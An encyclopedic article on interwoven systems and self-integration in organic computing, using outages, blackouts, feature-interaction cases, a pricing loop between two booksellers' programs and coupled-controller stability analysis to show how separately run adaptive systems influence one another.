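# Interwoven systems and the self-integration of independently built adaptive systems

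## What interwoven systems and self-integration are

An interwoven system is a set of separately run technical systems that affect one another, partly in ways their designers did not define in advance. Computer scientists in Germany and Switzerland described such systems under this name in 2014. Since then, a small research community has looked for ways for the systems themselves to detect and handle these interactions while they run, which it calls self-integration.

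The failure of the internet telephone service Skype in August 2007 shows the kind of coupling involved. Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues (2016) use it as their first example in *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime*. Microsoft's and Skype's systems were linked through the computers of people who used both. After Microsoft sent out a Windows update, a huge number of computers around the world restarted at about the same time. Skype was then a peer-to-peer network that ran largely on its users' machines, so the restarts removed part of its capacity. When the machines came back, they flooded the remaining network with log-in requests. The overload spread and disrupted the automatic routines that should have repaired the damage, and Skype was unavailable for about two days.

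Windows updates disturbed Skype, with no effect in return. Researchers in the field still call this "mutual influence", by which they mean any effect of one autonomous system's settings or actions on another's performance, even if the effect is one-way.

### Adaptive systems and organic computing

An adaptive system changes its own behaviour in response to what it observes. It can do this with fixed rules, like a traffic light that stays green while cars keep arriving. Many adaptive systems also learn from experience which responses work. Skype's repair routines made it adaptive in the simpler, rule-following sense.

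Organic computing is a research programme on technical systems that organise and adapt themselves while people keep control of them. "Organic" refers to life-like properties, not biological material. The programme grew out of a workshop held by the German computer science society in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded a national programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. In *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) define an organic system as one with sensors and actuators that adapts on its own to the conditions it perceives and keeps improving its own usefulness. They warn against expecting higher performance from it. An organic system may be no faster than a conventional one in normal operation, but it is supposed to return to an acceptable level of performance sooner after a disturbance. To make this possible, engineers leave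 many decisions to the running system that they would once have made during design.

Such a system usually has an observer/controller design, in which a productive part does the job and an observer and a controller sit on top of it. The observer takes measurements and condenses them into a description of the situation. The controller uses that description to decide whether to change the productive part's configuration (its settings taken together). At a road junction, the signals are the productive part, the observer counts cars, and the controller lengthens or shortens the green phases. If the controller learns, it also needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing at a given moment. At the junction, this could be the negative of the average waiting time.

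This design works on one system at a time and treats everything else as its environment, which may include other adaptive systems. For example, the controller at the next junction also adjusts its green phases, and the route planners in the cars react to both controllers. In *Engineering and Mastering Interwoven Systems*, a paper for a February 2014 workshop in Lübeck, Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues observed that research on organic computing had mostly studied fairly uniform, closed systems and had neglected the influences between independent ones. They proposed the term "interwoven system" to cover this gap.

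### The definitions of 2014 and 2016

The 2014 definition builds on an older idea, the system of systems. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) set two tests for that term. The components must be able to do useful work on their own when separated, and their owners must actually run them separately, for their own purposes. An air defence network qualifies if its radars and missile batteries can and do operate independently, but a single missile does not, because its motor and sensor are useless apart.

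Engineers also credit Maier with a longer list of five features. The 2014 paper took this list from a 2001 paper by Sage and Cuppan, added three features, and required all eight. In 2016, Tomforde, Rudolph, Bellman and Würtz cut the list to four properties, one of them new.

| Feature | Meaning | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Each system pursues its own goals and would keep working alone | Required | Not listed |
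| Managerial independence | Each system has its own administration and maintenance | Required | Not listed, though heterogeneity covers different authorities |
| Geographic distribution | The systems are in different places and exchange data | Required | Not listed |
| Emergent behaviour | The whole behaves in ways that no part does by itself | Required | Not listed |
| Evolutionary development | Structure and functions keep changing, with little outside control | Required | Not listed |
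| Mutual influence | One system's actions affect others, partly in ways nobody defined at the design stage | Required | Listed |
| Heterogeneity | The systems differ in kind, purpose or owner | Required | Listed |
| Uncertainty | Nobody can fully predict the parts or the whole | Required | Listed |
| Real-time demands | The systems must act before deadlines | Not listed | Listed |

Mutual influence is the most important addition. The 2014 paper gives the example of a combined heat and power plant that serves both a district heating network and an electricity grid. On an unexpectedly cold evening, the heating network needs more heat, so the plant raises its output. Because the plant cannot make heat without making electricity, the grid also receives power it may not need. The grid's controllers then have to respond to a change that began in the heating network.

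Requiring all eight features causes problems, though. One of them is geographic distribution, which Maier had explicitly rejected as a test. He argued that an air defence system under one strong command poses the same design problem whether it fits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles, since distance only limits what kinds of connection are possible. The 2014 paper partly concedes this by counting a data centre inside a single building as distributed, so the requirement excludes almost nothing.

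A more serious difficulty is that several of the eight are abilities one would like such a system to have. Under emergent behaviour, the paper states that interwoven systems can recognise emergent effects and act on them. Under heterogeneity, it calls for security mechanisms and ways of establishing trust. Two systems that disturb each other without noticing would then fail the definition, even though these are the systems that need attention. The paper's account of power supply has the same ambiguity. It describes today's grid as already a system of systems, but says the future grid "will change towards" an interwoven one.

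The 2016 version drops the requirement of enormous size and allows for simple interwoven systems that present methods can handle, but it still confuses the problem with the remedy. Before listing the four properties, it defines interwoven systems as those in which as many elements as possible have "interweaving capabilities". These capabilities are detecting dependencies while running, adjusting goals, continually redesigning the system's own settings or structure, and improving over the long term. Neither Skype nor Windows had any of them in 2007, so a literal reading of the definition excludes the leading example given of an interwoven system. A footnote explains that engineers will never get access to every element, so the practical aim is to reduce failures by equipping as many as they can. That is a sensible goal for a research programme, but it does not belong in a definition of the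 systems that need the help.

Of the four properties, mutual influence and heterogeneity are the ones that distinguish interwoven systems. Uncertainty and real-time demands exclude little, since few large technical systems are fully predictable and another footnote allows deadlines from milliseconds to years. The paper seems inconsistent about how much it is defining. It sets out to define a "system class", but later in the same section it says that the term is "not meant to define a novel class of systems" and should direct attention to a fast-growing set of systems with shared difficulties.

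Later descriptions have not settled the definition. Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018), in *Self-improving System Integration*, treat an interwoven system as a system of systems with particular properties. By 2021 a largely overlapping group was describing interwoven systems as ones that integrate themselves and adapt to each other, which defines them entirely by the proposed remedy. The call for papers of SISSY (2025), the field's annual workshop, describes an interwoven system as one that cuts across several technical domains and combines conventional, self-adapting and human systems. Without the hoped-for abilities, the 2014 and 2016 definitions share a usable core, which is that the systems are run separately and influence each other in ways that no one fully designed.

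### How the idea differs from a system of systems

Interwoven systems differ from systems of systems in several ways, according to the 2016 paper. People usually assemble a system of systems for a stated purpose. An interwoven system may arise from temporary conditions such as an emergency, or almost by accident as people connect components over the years. It may also have no part that contains detailed information about the others and no one with authority over the whole. In 2018, Bellman and colleagues compared this with the internet, where common standards govern some things and users add the rest as they please.

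The internet, however, is Maier's classic example of a system of systems, and he wrote that such a system "may arise partially by accident". SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, sorts systems of systems into four types by how independent their parts are. In the "directed" type, a central manager runs the whole for a set purpose. The "acknowledged" type has a manager and shared objectives, but the owners of the parts keep their independence. In the "collaborative" type, the participants agree on a purpose and cooperate more or less voluntarily. The "virtual" type has no central management and no agreed purpose. The article also reports the terms "accidental" and "discovered" for systems of systems that nobody recognises as such until they become important. An interwoven system without purpose or authority would fit among these. The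 2016 paper writes of "many" and "most" systems of systems, not all, so on these points interwoven systems differ from them in degree.

Two other differences are easier to defend. The international standard that SEBoK quotes defines a system of systems as a set of systems that interact to provide a capability none of them has alone. Interwoven systems need not provide a joint capability. For example, a Windows update and a large number of Skype log-ins together caused only an outage.

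The other difference concerns interfaces, the defined points at which systems exchange signals or data. Maier focuses almost entirely on them. When the parts are highly independent, the architect can shape only the standards by which they communicate, and "there is nothing else to architect". But interwoven systems may also influence each other through shared users or a common heating network, without using any interface that anyone specified. Nobody can write a standard for such an influence until a person or system has detected it, which is presumably why the 2016 list of capabilities begins with detecting dependencies.

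### Self-integration

Engineers normally integrate systems, joining parts into a working whole, before the result goes into service. They work to fixed specifications, test for the uses they have thought of, and eventually finish. *Self-improving System Integration* (Bellman, Botev and colleagues, 2021) defines self-integration as "an ongoing autonomous process" that links different kinds of computing systems, devices and software to accomplish system goals. This process recognises connections between systems, turns them into purposeful interaction and tests them. It also configures the systems for their current circumstances. The term "self-integration" does not specify what carries out this work. Each system may do it for itself, a central component may do it, or the two approaches may be combined, which Bellman and colleagues expect to be common.

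The process never finishes, because partner systems change, on purpose or through faults, new ones arrive, and the goals and surroundings shift. The systems' own decisions also change the conditions for one another. When the heat and power plant settles into a new schedule, the grid has to adjust again, and its response may lead the plant to change its schedule once more. Researchers therefore want each system to keep assessing and maintaining its integration status, meaning how well it currently fits into the combination around it. In *Autonomous Self-Integration in Interwoven Systems*, Hähner, von Mammen and Tomforde write that this would require a system to adjust its behaviour, choose its partners, measure how successful the integration is, model itself and its neighbours, and judge which systems to trust. It would also need the freedom to accept a worse state for a while.

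Self-integration has limits, according to the 2021 paper. Each system decides from partial information and from its own position, so the arrangement it negotiates will be imperfect, and integration at run time will not match months of careful study by engineers. For critical systems, the paper raises the option of keeping people involved.

They also distinguish integration from inter-operation. Systems that interoperate can work together but treat each other as black boxes and may otherwise act independently. Integrated systems depend on one another in interlocking ways and share some of their internal capabilities. If the operator of the heat and power plant only sends its output figures to the grid in an agreed format, the two interoperate. They begin to integrate when the plant plans its output around the grid's needs and the grid relies on the plant to do so.

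Self-integration can be explicit or implicit. Explicit self-integration, also called collaboration, happens when systems connect on purpose to reach more or less well-defined goals. Implicit self-integration happens when systems share an environment and affect one another through it, directly or indirectly, with no common purpose at the start. The result can be unplanned cooperation, competition or a hazard. The Skype outage is an example of implicit self-integration, which accounts for most of the difficulty of interwoven systems.

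The implicit kind fits awkwardly into the authors' scheme, because they say that integration requires purposeful interaction but also count a case with no shared purpose as integration. The most likely way to reconcile these claims is through the first of the two tasks: self-integration proper starts only when a system recognises the implicit coupling and deliberately responds to it. Even then, there may be no best outcome. The authors say that competing systems can reach only a stable state or equilibrium, since no state is desirable for all of them.

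A system may sometimes do better by deliberately disconnecting from the others, and cutting a connection may also contain a failure that is spreading between systems. The paper cites evidence for this from research on networks and from industry, but identifies no work on self-integrating systems that had tried it.

### The SISSY workshops

Most of this research has centred on an initiative called SISSY ("self-improving system integration"). Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz (2014), in *Self-Improving System Integration*, introduced its first workshop, held in London on 8 September 2014 with nine papers, as a forum for systems that integrate continually and evolve "towards an optimised and stable solution". Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz (2016), in *Self-Improving System Integration*, record the next two, in Grenoble in 2015 and Würzburg in 2016, and the workshop has run every year since. Bellman,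 Diaconescu and Tomforde (2021) edited a special issue of *Future Generation Computer Systems* on the subject, and in the same year Bellman and colleagues wrote that the initiative had "not yet fully achieved its goal". Workshops followed online in 2022, in Toronto in 2023 and in Aarhus in 2024, and the twelfth took place in Tokyo on 29 September 2025. Six of its twelve papers were labelled "vision", which suggests that researchers are still working out what to build. In April 2026 ACSOS (2026), the conference on autonomic computing and self-organising systems that hosts the series, listed a thirteenth workshop for its September meeting in Cesena, Italy.

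## How separately built systems come to affect one another

Systems that different people built for different purposes usually become coupled because they draw on the same resource, serve the same users or act on the same surroundings. Engineers also sometimes connect two systems for convenience years after building them, and the connection lets one system affect the other in more ways than they intended.

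### Routes of coupling

Railway track is a simple example of a shared resource. As Tomforde and colleagues recount, a single public institution used to run the trains and the track in Germany. The European Union then demanded deregulation, and train companies now rent slots from a separate organisation that manages the track. The winner of a regional contract, which typically lasts 10 to 15 years, normally founds a subsidiary with its own operations department, whose procedures and interfaces may not fit those of the other companies. When one company's train breaks down, another company's trains queue behind it, even if the two companies have no dealings with each other.

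Coupling through shared users caused the Skype outage, since many people had both Skype and Windows on their computers.

Systems can affect one another through the physical environment, such as the roads they share. For example, a navigation service may send drivers down a quieter street. The traffic lights there detect the extra cars and lengthen their green phase, which makes the street faster, so the service may recommend it to still more drivers. Tomforde and colleagues note that this influence was less severe when drivers learned about traffic only from radio announcements and a radio data channel.

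Some systems are connected only later, as power companies' control networks were. The companies use these networks, known as SCADA ("supervisory control and data acquisition"), to monitor and operate their equipment. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), engineers had meant many of them to stay isolated. Companies later linked them to the internet, directly or indirectly, for business and operational reasons such as remote monitoring. In January 2003 an internet worm called Slammer took down monitoring computers at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant that was out of service at the time. The industry's reliability council concluded that the worm caused no outages but blocked commands that operated other utilities. Slammer was malicious, but harmless traffic in large enough amounts could have taken the same path.

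These influences differ in how easily the systems involved can notice them. Rudolph (2020), in *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems*, calls an influence direct if it is easy to observe, and indirect if it is hard to observe or hidden. Hidden influences arise especially through things the individual systems cannot perceive, such as the environment's reaction to several systems at once. For example, the traffic lights' controller counts more cars but cannot tell from the count that the navigation service's recommendation sent them.

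On this definition, whether an influence is direct depends on what the systems can measure, not on how many steps lie between them. A long path counts as direct if the systems can follow every step, while even a single cable can carry an indirect influence if nobody has recorded that the cable exists. Tomforde and colleagues write that detecting an indirect influence makes it direct, and that a system may then be able to change it.

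### Feature interaction in telephones and homes

Telephone companies ran into unplanned coupling well before organic computing existed. They sold a growing number of extra features that were designed by separate teams and worked well on their own. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation. Call forwarding on busy sends such a call to another number. If a subscriber has both features, a second call triggers both, but the exchange cannot hold the call and also forward it. Engineers named this kind of conflict "feature interaction" and held a first international workshop on it in 1992.

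An engineer who has both specifications can settle this conflict in advance by giving one feature priority. Settling every conflict this way is difficult because there are so many combinations. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three or more features are combined.

Conflicts between the features of different subscribers are harder to find. Suppose a parent bars calls from the family telephone to an expensive number. A child calls a friend who forwards all calls to that number, and the call goes through. The barring feature checked only the number the child dialled, and the forwarding feature did what the friend had asked. If different companies serve the two households, neither might have a record of both the barring and the forwarding.

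The problem has returned in smart homes. Tomforde and colleagues describe households that combine televisions, fridges and shutters from different manufacturers, including older devices not designed for smart homes. Residents or manufacturers add rules to control these devices. One rule might open a window when the air gets stale, and another might turn up the radiator when the room falls below 20 °C. On a winter evening, the open window would cool the room while the radiator heated it.

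Some conflicts between such rules are as visible as the one between call waiting and call forwarding. If two rules send opposite commands to the same lamp, a central hub can find the conflict by comparing the commands. Comparing commands doesn't reveal the conflict between the window and the radiator, because the two rules control different devices and affect each other only through the temperature of the room. To predict that conflict, the hub would need a model of the room that includes the heat lost through open windows.

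### Skype and Gmail

Tomforde and colleagues motivate their 2016 paper with the Skype outage of 2007, the Gmail outage of 2009 and the North American blackout of 2003. Coupling played a part in all three, but the original reports contradict several details in the paper and show that two of the cases are weaker examples of interwoven systems than the paper suggests.

Skype confirmed that the restarts triggered the failure, in a statement quoted at length in Disruptive Telephony's *It's official* (2007). But Skype described "a routine set of patches", whereas the 2016 paper describes a high-priority routing patch. Budd (2007), writing for Microsoft in *Questions about last Tuesday's release and Skype*, also said that the company had checked the restarts, the size of the updates and the speed of distribution, and found nothing unusual.

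Disruptive Telephony asked at the time why Skype failed if the update was normal, since Microsoft had been releasing patches on the second Tuesday of each month for years and Skype had survived them. Skype partly blamed its own software, saying that its network could normally repair itself but that the restarts had exposed "a previously unseen software bug" in the algorithm that allocated network resources. Its spokesman also spoke of a "perfect storm", in which exceptionally high traffic coincided with the restarts, according to a news item in Cyberstephanians' *It was a dark and stormy upgrade, and it won't happen again* (2007).

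In *The Skype Outage* (2007), the security researcher Steven Bellovin inferred from Skype's statement how the failure probably spread. Excess load crashes one server. Its users' programs then connect to another server, which crashes under the combined load. Bellovin compared this with a collapse of AT&T's long-distance network, in which a telephone switch restarting after a crash sent a recovery message that could crash its neighbours. When they restarted, they sent the same message, sometimes crashing the first switch again. Bellovin added that such failures are very hard to test for, because no laboratory has enough client machines to reproduce the load.

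Skype named the restarts as the trigger for the outage, so Budd went too far in concluding that it was "not related to Tuesday's updates". The restarts had probably affected Skype every month without visible harm, until heavy traffic and a bug left it unable to absorb them. The outage is a good example of a hidden influence between systems with different owners, but not of two systems adapting to each other, because the influence ran only one way.

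Gmail's outage on 24 February 2009 involved only one company's systems. It lasted about two and a half hours, according to *Update on today's Gmail outage* (Cruz, 2009). During routine maintenance at a European data centre, Google had sent that centre's users to another one, which normally causes no disruption. But a few months earlier, Google had introduced software meant to keep data geographically close to its owner. According to an incident report for business customers (Google, 2009), this software triggered a latent bug in Gmail's code, and the second data centre became overloaded. Google's systems automatically shifted the traffic elsewhere, which overloaded more data centres. Engineers needed about an hour to bring the problem under control.

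Tomforde and colleagues interpret this as a coupling between the data centres, the behaviour of users and "location-specific business strategies". Neither of Google's accounts mentions a change in user behaviour. Google's software moved the users' traffic, and Google's engineers could rebalance it because they controlled all the data centres involved. The case is closer to feature interaction. Moving users during maintenance, keeping data near its owner and shifting traffic away from a failure are all sensible measures, but together they triggered a bug and then spread its effects.

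Single ownership does not prevent hidden coupling, even if it makes repairs easier. One reason, given in the 2014 paper by Tomforde and colleagues, is that operators of large computing centres add equipment in stages, so several generations of hardware and software have to work together in combinations that nobody has fully tested. Still, the Gmail outage is weak evidence about separately controlled systems, where no one can inspect and adjust all the parts.

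### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 did involve many owners. It affected an area with about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states. The 2016 paper gives a figure of more than 55 million households, which would be well over 100 million people. It also puts the duration at roughly 18 hours, but some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

The paper is also wrong about the cause. It attributes the blackout mainly to the shutdown of a nuclear plant at Eastlake, Ohio, combined with the load on the network at the time. Eastlake was a coal-fired station, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Eastlake Power Plant*. One of its units did shut down at 13:31, but the task force concluded that this "did not initiate the blackout". Just before 15:05, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. The investigators also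 ruled out heavy power flows across the region as a cause. The loss of the unit did matter later. In the investigators' simulations with the unit running, no line exceeded its emergency limit even after the first major line had failed.

The task force considered the most important causes to be computer failures at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy and contact between its power lines and trees. At about 14:14, the alarm software in the company's control room stopped working, and for over an hour no one there realized that the computers were failing. Starting at 15:05, three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that the company had not kept short enough. Their current shifted to other lines and overloaded them.

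At 16:05:57 an automatic relay disconnected another major line, Sammis-Star. This type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. A low result normally indicates a short circuit, but a severe overload at low voltage also produces a low result. The relay worked as designed, even though Sammis-Star had no short circuit. The disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines, where many relays reacted the same way. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

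This part of the blackout comes closest to what researchers call mutual influence. Each relay protected its own piece of equipment, but together the relays spread the overload through a grid that many companies shared. The task force found that the companies had neither coordinated nor intended to coordinate their protection settings for lines, generators and emergency power cuts to limit a cascade. Disconnection also helped to contain the damage, as most areas to the south and west kept their power once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

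But the companies had joined their grids on purpose and knew that they depended on one another, so a smaller episode that afternoon is a better example of hidden influence. At 14:02 a line in southern Ohio failed, with no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy. MISO, which coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy's area, used software to estimate the state of the grid from measurements. The failed line was in another coordinator's area, and nobody had linked its status to MISO's software. The software's model therefore still included the line and did not match the measurements, so the calculation failed. An analyst had also forgotten to switch the software's automatic runs back on after an earlier repair. As a result, MISO could not warn FirstEnergy in time that losing another line would cause overloads.

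The 2016 paper also quotes the report's finding that links between SCADA networks and other systems "introduced vulnerabilities", and presents it as evidence of a hidden dependency behind the blackout. The finding comes from the task force's security working group, which used it to support a recommendation that companies plan and document their computer security. The group found no evidence that an attack or a worm had contributed to the blackout. The links are a real example of coupling that companies added for convenience, but the quoted passage does not connect them with the events of 14 August.

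### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after automatic equipment at separately owned power plants reacted to the same rising voltage. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described the sequence in a factual report that October. In the half hour before the collapse, grid operators twice had to damp oscillations, partly by reducing exports to France. These measures worked but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to increase it.

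Power plants can lower the grid's voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Shortly before 12:33, protective equipment began to disconnect plants because the voltage was too high. Disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and equipment elsewhere disconnected more plants. The grid collapsed within about half a minute.

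The plants influenced one another, whereas the influence between Windows and Skype ran in only one direction. When one plant disconnected, the voltage rose for the others, and each further disconnection raised it again for those still running. Protective equipment responded to the voltage at its own location, regardless of how this would affect the other plants.

As in 2003, the owners had connected to the grid deliberately and under common rules, so the coupling was known. The Spanish government's investigation, published in June 2025, found that the grid operator had scheduled too little voltage control for the day, that some conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. None of the protective equipment learned from experience, and fixed rules were enough to produce the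 cascade.

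## Why systems that adapt well alone can fail together

In the Iberian blackout, each protective device protected its own plant but made the voltage problem worse for the others. Systems that react far more gently can also disrupt each other. For example, two controllers that each correct their own errors quickly when running on their own can increase both errors once they are coupled.

### Two controllers that halve their errors

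Suppose a controller keeps some quantity near a target, such as the temperature of a room, and halves its error at every step. An error of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappears. A second controller in the next room does the same. Now suppose that at every step each controller also picks up 0.6 of the other's error. If x and y are the two errors, their next values are:

next x = 0.5x + 0.6y
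next y = 0.6x + 0.5y

If both errors start at 1, they grow to 1.1 after one step and 1.21 after two, and they double about every seven steps. Each controller still removes half of its own error at each step, but its neighbour adds more than that.

The problem may take a while to appear. If the errors x and y start at 1 and 0, they are 0.5 and 0.6 after one step, and 0.61 and 0.60 after two. Anyone watching the first room would think the controller was working. Both errors pass 1 at the eighth step and keep growing.

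This happens because each step multiplies the sum of the errors by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and their difference by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. These factors are the system's eigenvalues, and a system of this kind is stable only if all its eigenvalues have a size below 1. Here the difference dies out almost at once, while the sum grows by 10% a step. With a cross-effect below 0.5, both would die out.

Cross-effects of opposite sign produce swings. Suppose each step now adds 0.9y to x and −0.9x to y. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, the next values of x are 0.5, −0.56, −1.09, −0.50, 0.66 and 1.19. The eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.9i, with modulus √(0.25 + 0.81), or about 1.03, so the swings grow by about 3% a step. Each swing takes about six steps. Tomforde and colleagues warned in 2014 that mutual influences could easily lead to such oscillation.

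In these examples, errors keep growing only if x and y affect each other. If y affects x but x has no effect on y, both errors die out, however strong the influence is, though they may do damage first. With a one-way cross-effect of 5, an error of 1 in y raises the error in x to 5, where it stays for another step before fading. The Windows restarts gave Skype a one-way shock of this sort, and the loop that spread the failure was probably inside Skype's own network.

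### The small-gain condition

Control engineers have a general test for loops like these, based on each system's gain, which is the most by which the system can amplify an outside disturbance. In the first example, if the neighbour's error stayed at 1, the controller's own error would settle at 1.2, because at that level the controller removes 0.6 at each step and receives 0.6 from the neighbour. Its gain is therefore 1.2.

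Under the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, two systems that are stable on their own remain stable when connected in a loop if the product of their gains is less than 1. In the example the product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so the theorem does not guarantee stability. With cross-effects of 0.4, each gain would be 0.8 and the product 0.64, so the pair would be stable.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a system is unstable. Most small-gain results give only sufficient conditions, according to *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009). For instance, cross-effects of 0.7 and −0.7 give gains of 1.4 and a product of 1.96, but the errors still shrink by about 14% a step. The test ignores the signs of the effects, and here the opposite signs help stabilize the system.

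Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the condition to more than two systems. Their version generalises the rule for linear gains, which requires every eigenvalue of the matrix of gains to have an absolute value below 1. Checking a large network can still take some work. One example in *Reduction of the small gain condition for large-scale interconnections* (2012) leaves eight loops to check even after the network is simplified, and the longest loop runs through five systems.

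The approach is attractive because engineers can work from the parts. Analysing a large nonlinear system directly is rarely feasible, according to *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024), whereas a small-gain test needs only the stability of each part, its gains and the pattern of connections. For interwoven systems, however, this information may not be available. A connection missing from the diagram could close a loop that no one has checked. The owners would also have to state how strongly their systems can react, and this may increase as a system learns.

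Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer (2015) accept part of this difficulty in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*. They write that organic systems can reach a goal without an explicit analytic model, but that without one there can be no specific control law and no proof of good behaviour. They rely instead on evidence that such systems work well in changing environments. That evidence is useful, but tests of one system in its usual surroundings cannot replace a bound on how it reacts to another adaptive system.

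### Two booksellers' pricing programs

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen described a pricing loop between two booksellers that he watched in April 2011. A member of his lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a classic 1992 book on developmental biology that was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

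Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore raised the prices by almost 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268).

Eisen's figures are closely consistent. Two rounds of repricing from $1,730,045.91 give bordeebook's later price of $3,536,675.57 to within two dollars. Eight more rounds come within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak that bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April.

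Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook's rule is that the seller did not have the book and would have had to buy a copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a price well above profnath's and counted on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have set a sensible price and stopped.

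The gains in this loop are the two factors. Profnath's rule reduced the price slightly, but far too little to offset bordeebook's 27% mark-up. To keep the price from rising, bordeebook would have had to keep its mark-up below about 0.17%. A price ceiling in either program would also have stopped the rise, but neither had one.

Both programs followed fixed rules and learned nothing. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook followed with $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much, so it was still using its old rule. If profnath had also kept its old rule, prices would have climbed again and passed $1.7 million after about 41 rounds.

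### Power controllers in a data centre

The booksellers' loop is easy to understand because it has only two rules and one price. Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues (2008), in *No “Power” Struggles*, studied a more complicated case, in which five kinds of power controller work in the same data centre. Companies could already buy all five:

- An efficiency controller slows a server's processor when there is little work.
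- A server power cap slows the processor when the server exceeds its power budget.
- An enclosure manager divides a power budget among the servers in one enclosure.
- A group manager does the same for a rack or a whole data centre.
- A workload controller moves work onto fewer machines and switches off the rest.

The efficiency controller and the power cap both set the processor's speed, so the efficiency controller can undo a cut the cap has just made. The workload controller and the caps can also form a loop. When a cap slows a server, the workload controller may wrongly treat the server as having spare capacity and send it more work. The extra work then requires more capping, which can again look like spare capacity.

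Raghavendra and colleagues measured the effects in a simulation that replayed load records from 180 servers at nine business sites. They modelled low-power blade servers and larger entry-level servers, and compared each arrangement with a data centre that had no power management.

| Machine and arrangement | Power saved | Performance lost | Violations of server power budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade server, coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
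| Blade server, uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Larger server, coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Larger server, uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

The uncoordinated controllers saved more power than the coordinated ones but lost three to four times as much performance. On the larger server they also exceeded the power budgets less often, which doesn't fit the paper's description of its results as consistent across scenarios. The case for coordination is stronger when budgets are tighter. When Raghavendra and colleagues tightened them on the blade servers, server-level violations reached 28% without coordination and 2% with it. In their laboratory, one real server running an efficiency controller and a power cap without coordination overheated under sustained heavy load.

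They fixed this by making one controller's output another's input. The power cap now raises the efficiency controller's target for how busy the processor should be, instead of changing the processor's speed directly, and the efficiency controller slows the processor to meet that target. The workload controller receives the power budgets and reports of any violations.

Leaving out one of these connections can be worse, by some measures, than having none. When the workload controller did not know the power budgets, violations on the blade servers rose to 23%, compared with 8% for controllers with no coordination. This matters for systems that integrate themselves, because they may well discover and manage some connections before others.

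Raghavendra and colleagues also proved that the efficiency controller and the power cap were stable together, under simplifying assumptions such as a slowly changing load. The proof depends on knowing both controllers' rules and limiting how strongly each reacts. Facebook later built a system that coordinates power across whole data centres. According to *Dynamo*, the paper describing it, most earlier work had left these decisions to single servers or small groups of them. One company can impose such a design on its own machines, but separate owners would have to agree on it.

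### When several systems learn at once

So far, each system has followed fixed rules. A learning system changes its rules, and what it should learn may depend on what the other systems are learning.

Researchers in organic computing describe a controller as searching for the highest point on a fitness landscape, a map that assigns a performance value to every possible configuration. *Population-Based Runtime Optimisation in Static and Dynamic Environments* (Cakar, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of landscape. In a static landscape, a configuration always has the same value. In a time-variant landscape, outside conditions change the values, so a signal plan that suits the morning traffic at a junction may be poor by midday. In a self-referential landscape, the systems' own behaviour changes the values, as when the fastest route across a city stops being the fastest because many drivers choose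 it.

The boundary between the last two kinds depends on what one counts as external. Cakar treats the changing traffic at a junction as an external condition, but if navigation services respond to the signals, as in the earlier example of the quieter street, the landscape is self-referential.

Kantert and colleagues point out that conventional controllers can follow a landscape that changes slowly, such as that of an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel. In a self-referential landscape, moving towards the current best point shifts the landscape. The coupled systems may then become unstable, depending on how fast their processes run.

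The size of the reaction matters too, as an invented example shows. Each morning 100 drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 10 cars on it. On the first day, 60 drivers take road A and need 16 minutes, while the other 40 take road B and need 14. If 10 drivers switch to B, both roads take 15 minutes and nobody has a reason to move. If 24 switch, B becomes 2.8 minutes slower than A, a larger gap than the original 2 minutes. If drivers react to that gap just as strongly, about 34 go back to A the next day, and the swings keep growing even though every driver who switched had correctly learned which road was faster the day before.

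In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, researchers call this problem non-stationarity. An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of each outcome. This stops being true when other agents are learning, even if nothing else in the environment changes. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected reward can then change while its behaviour stays the same, so the usual guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good strategy no longer apply.

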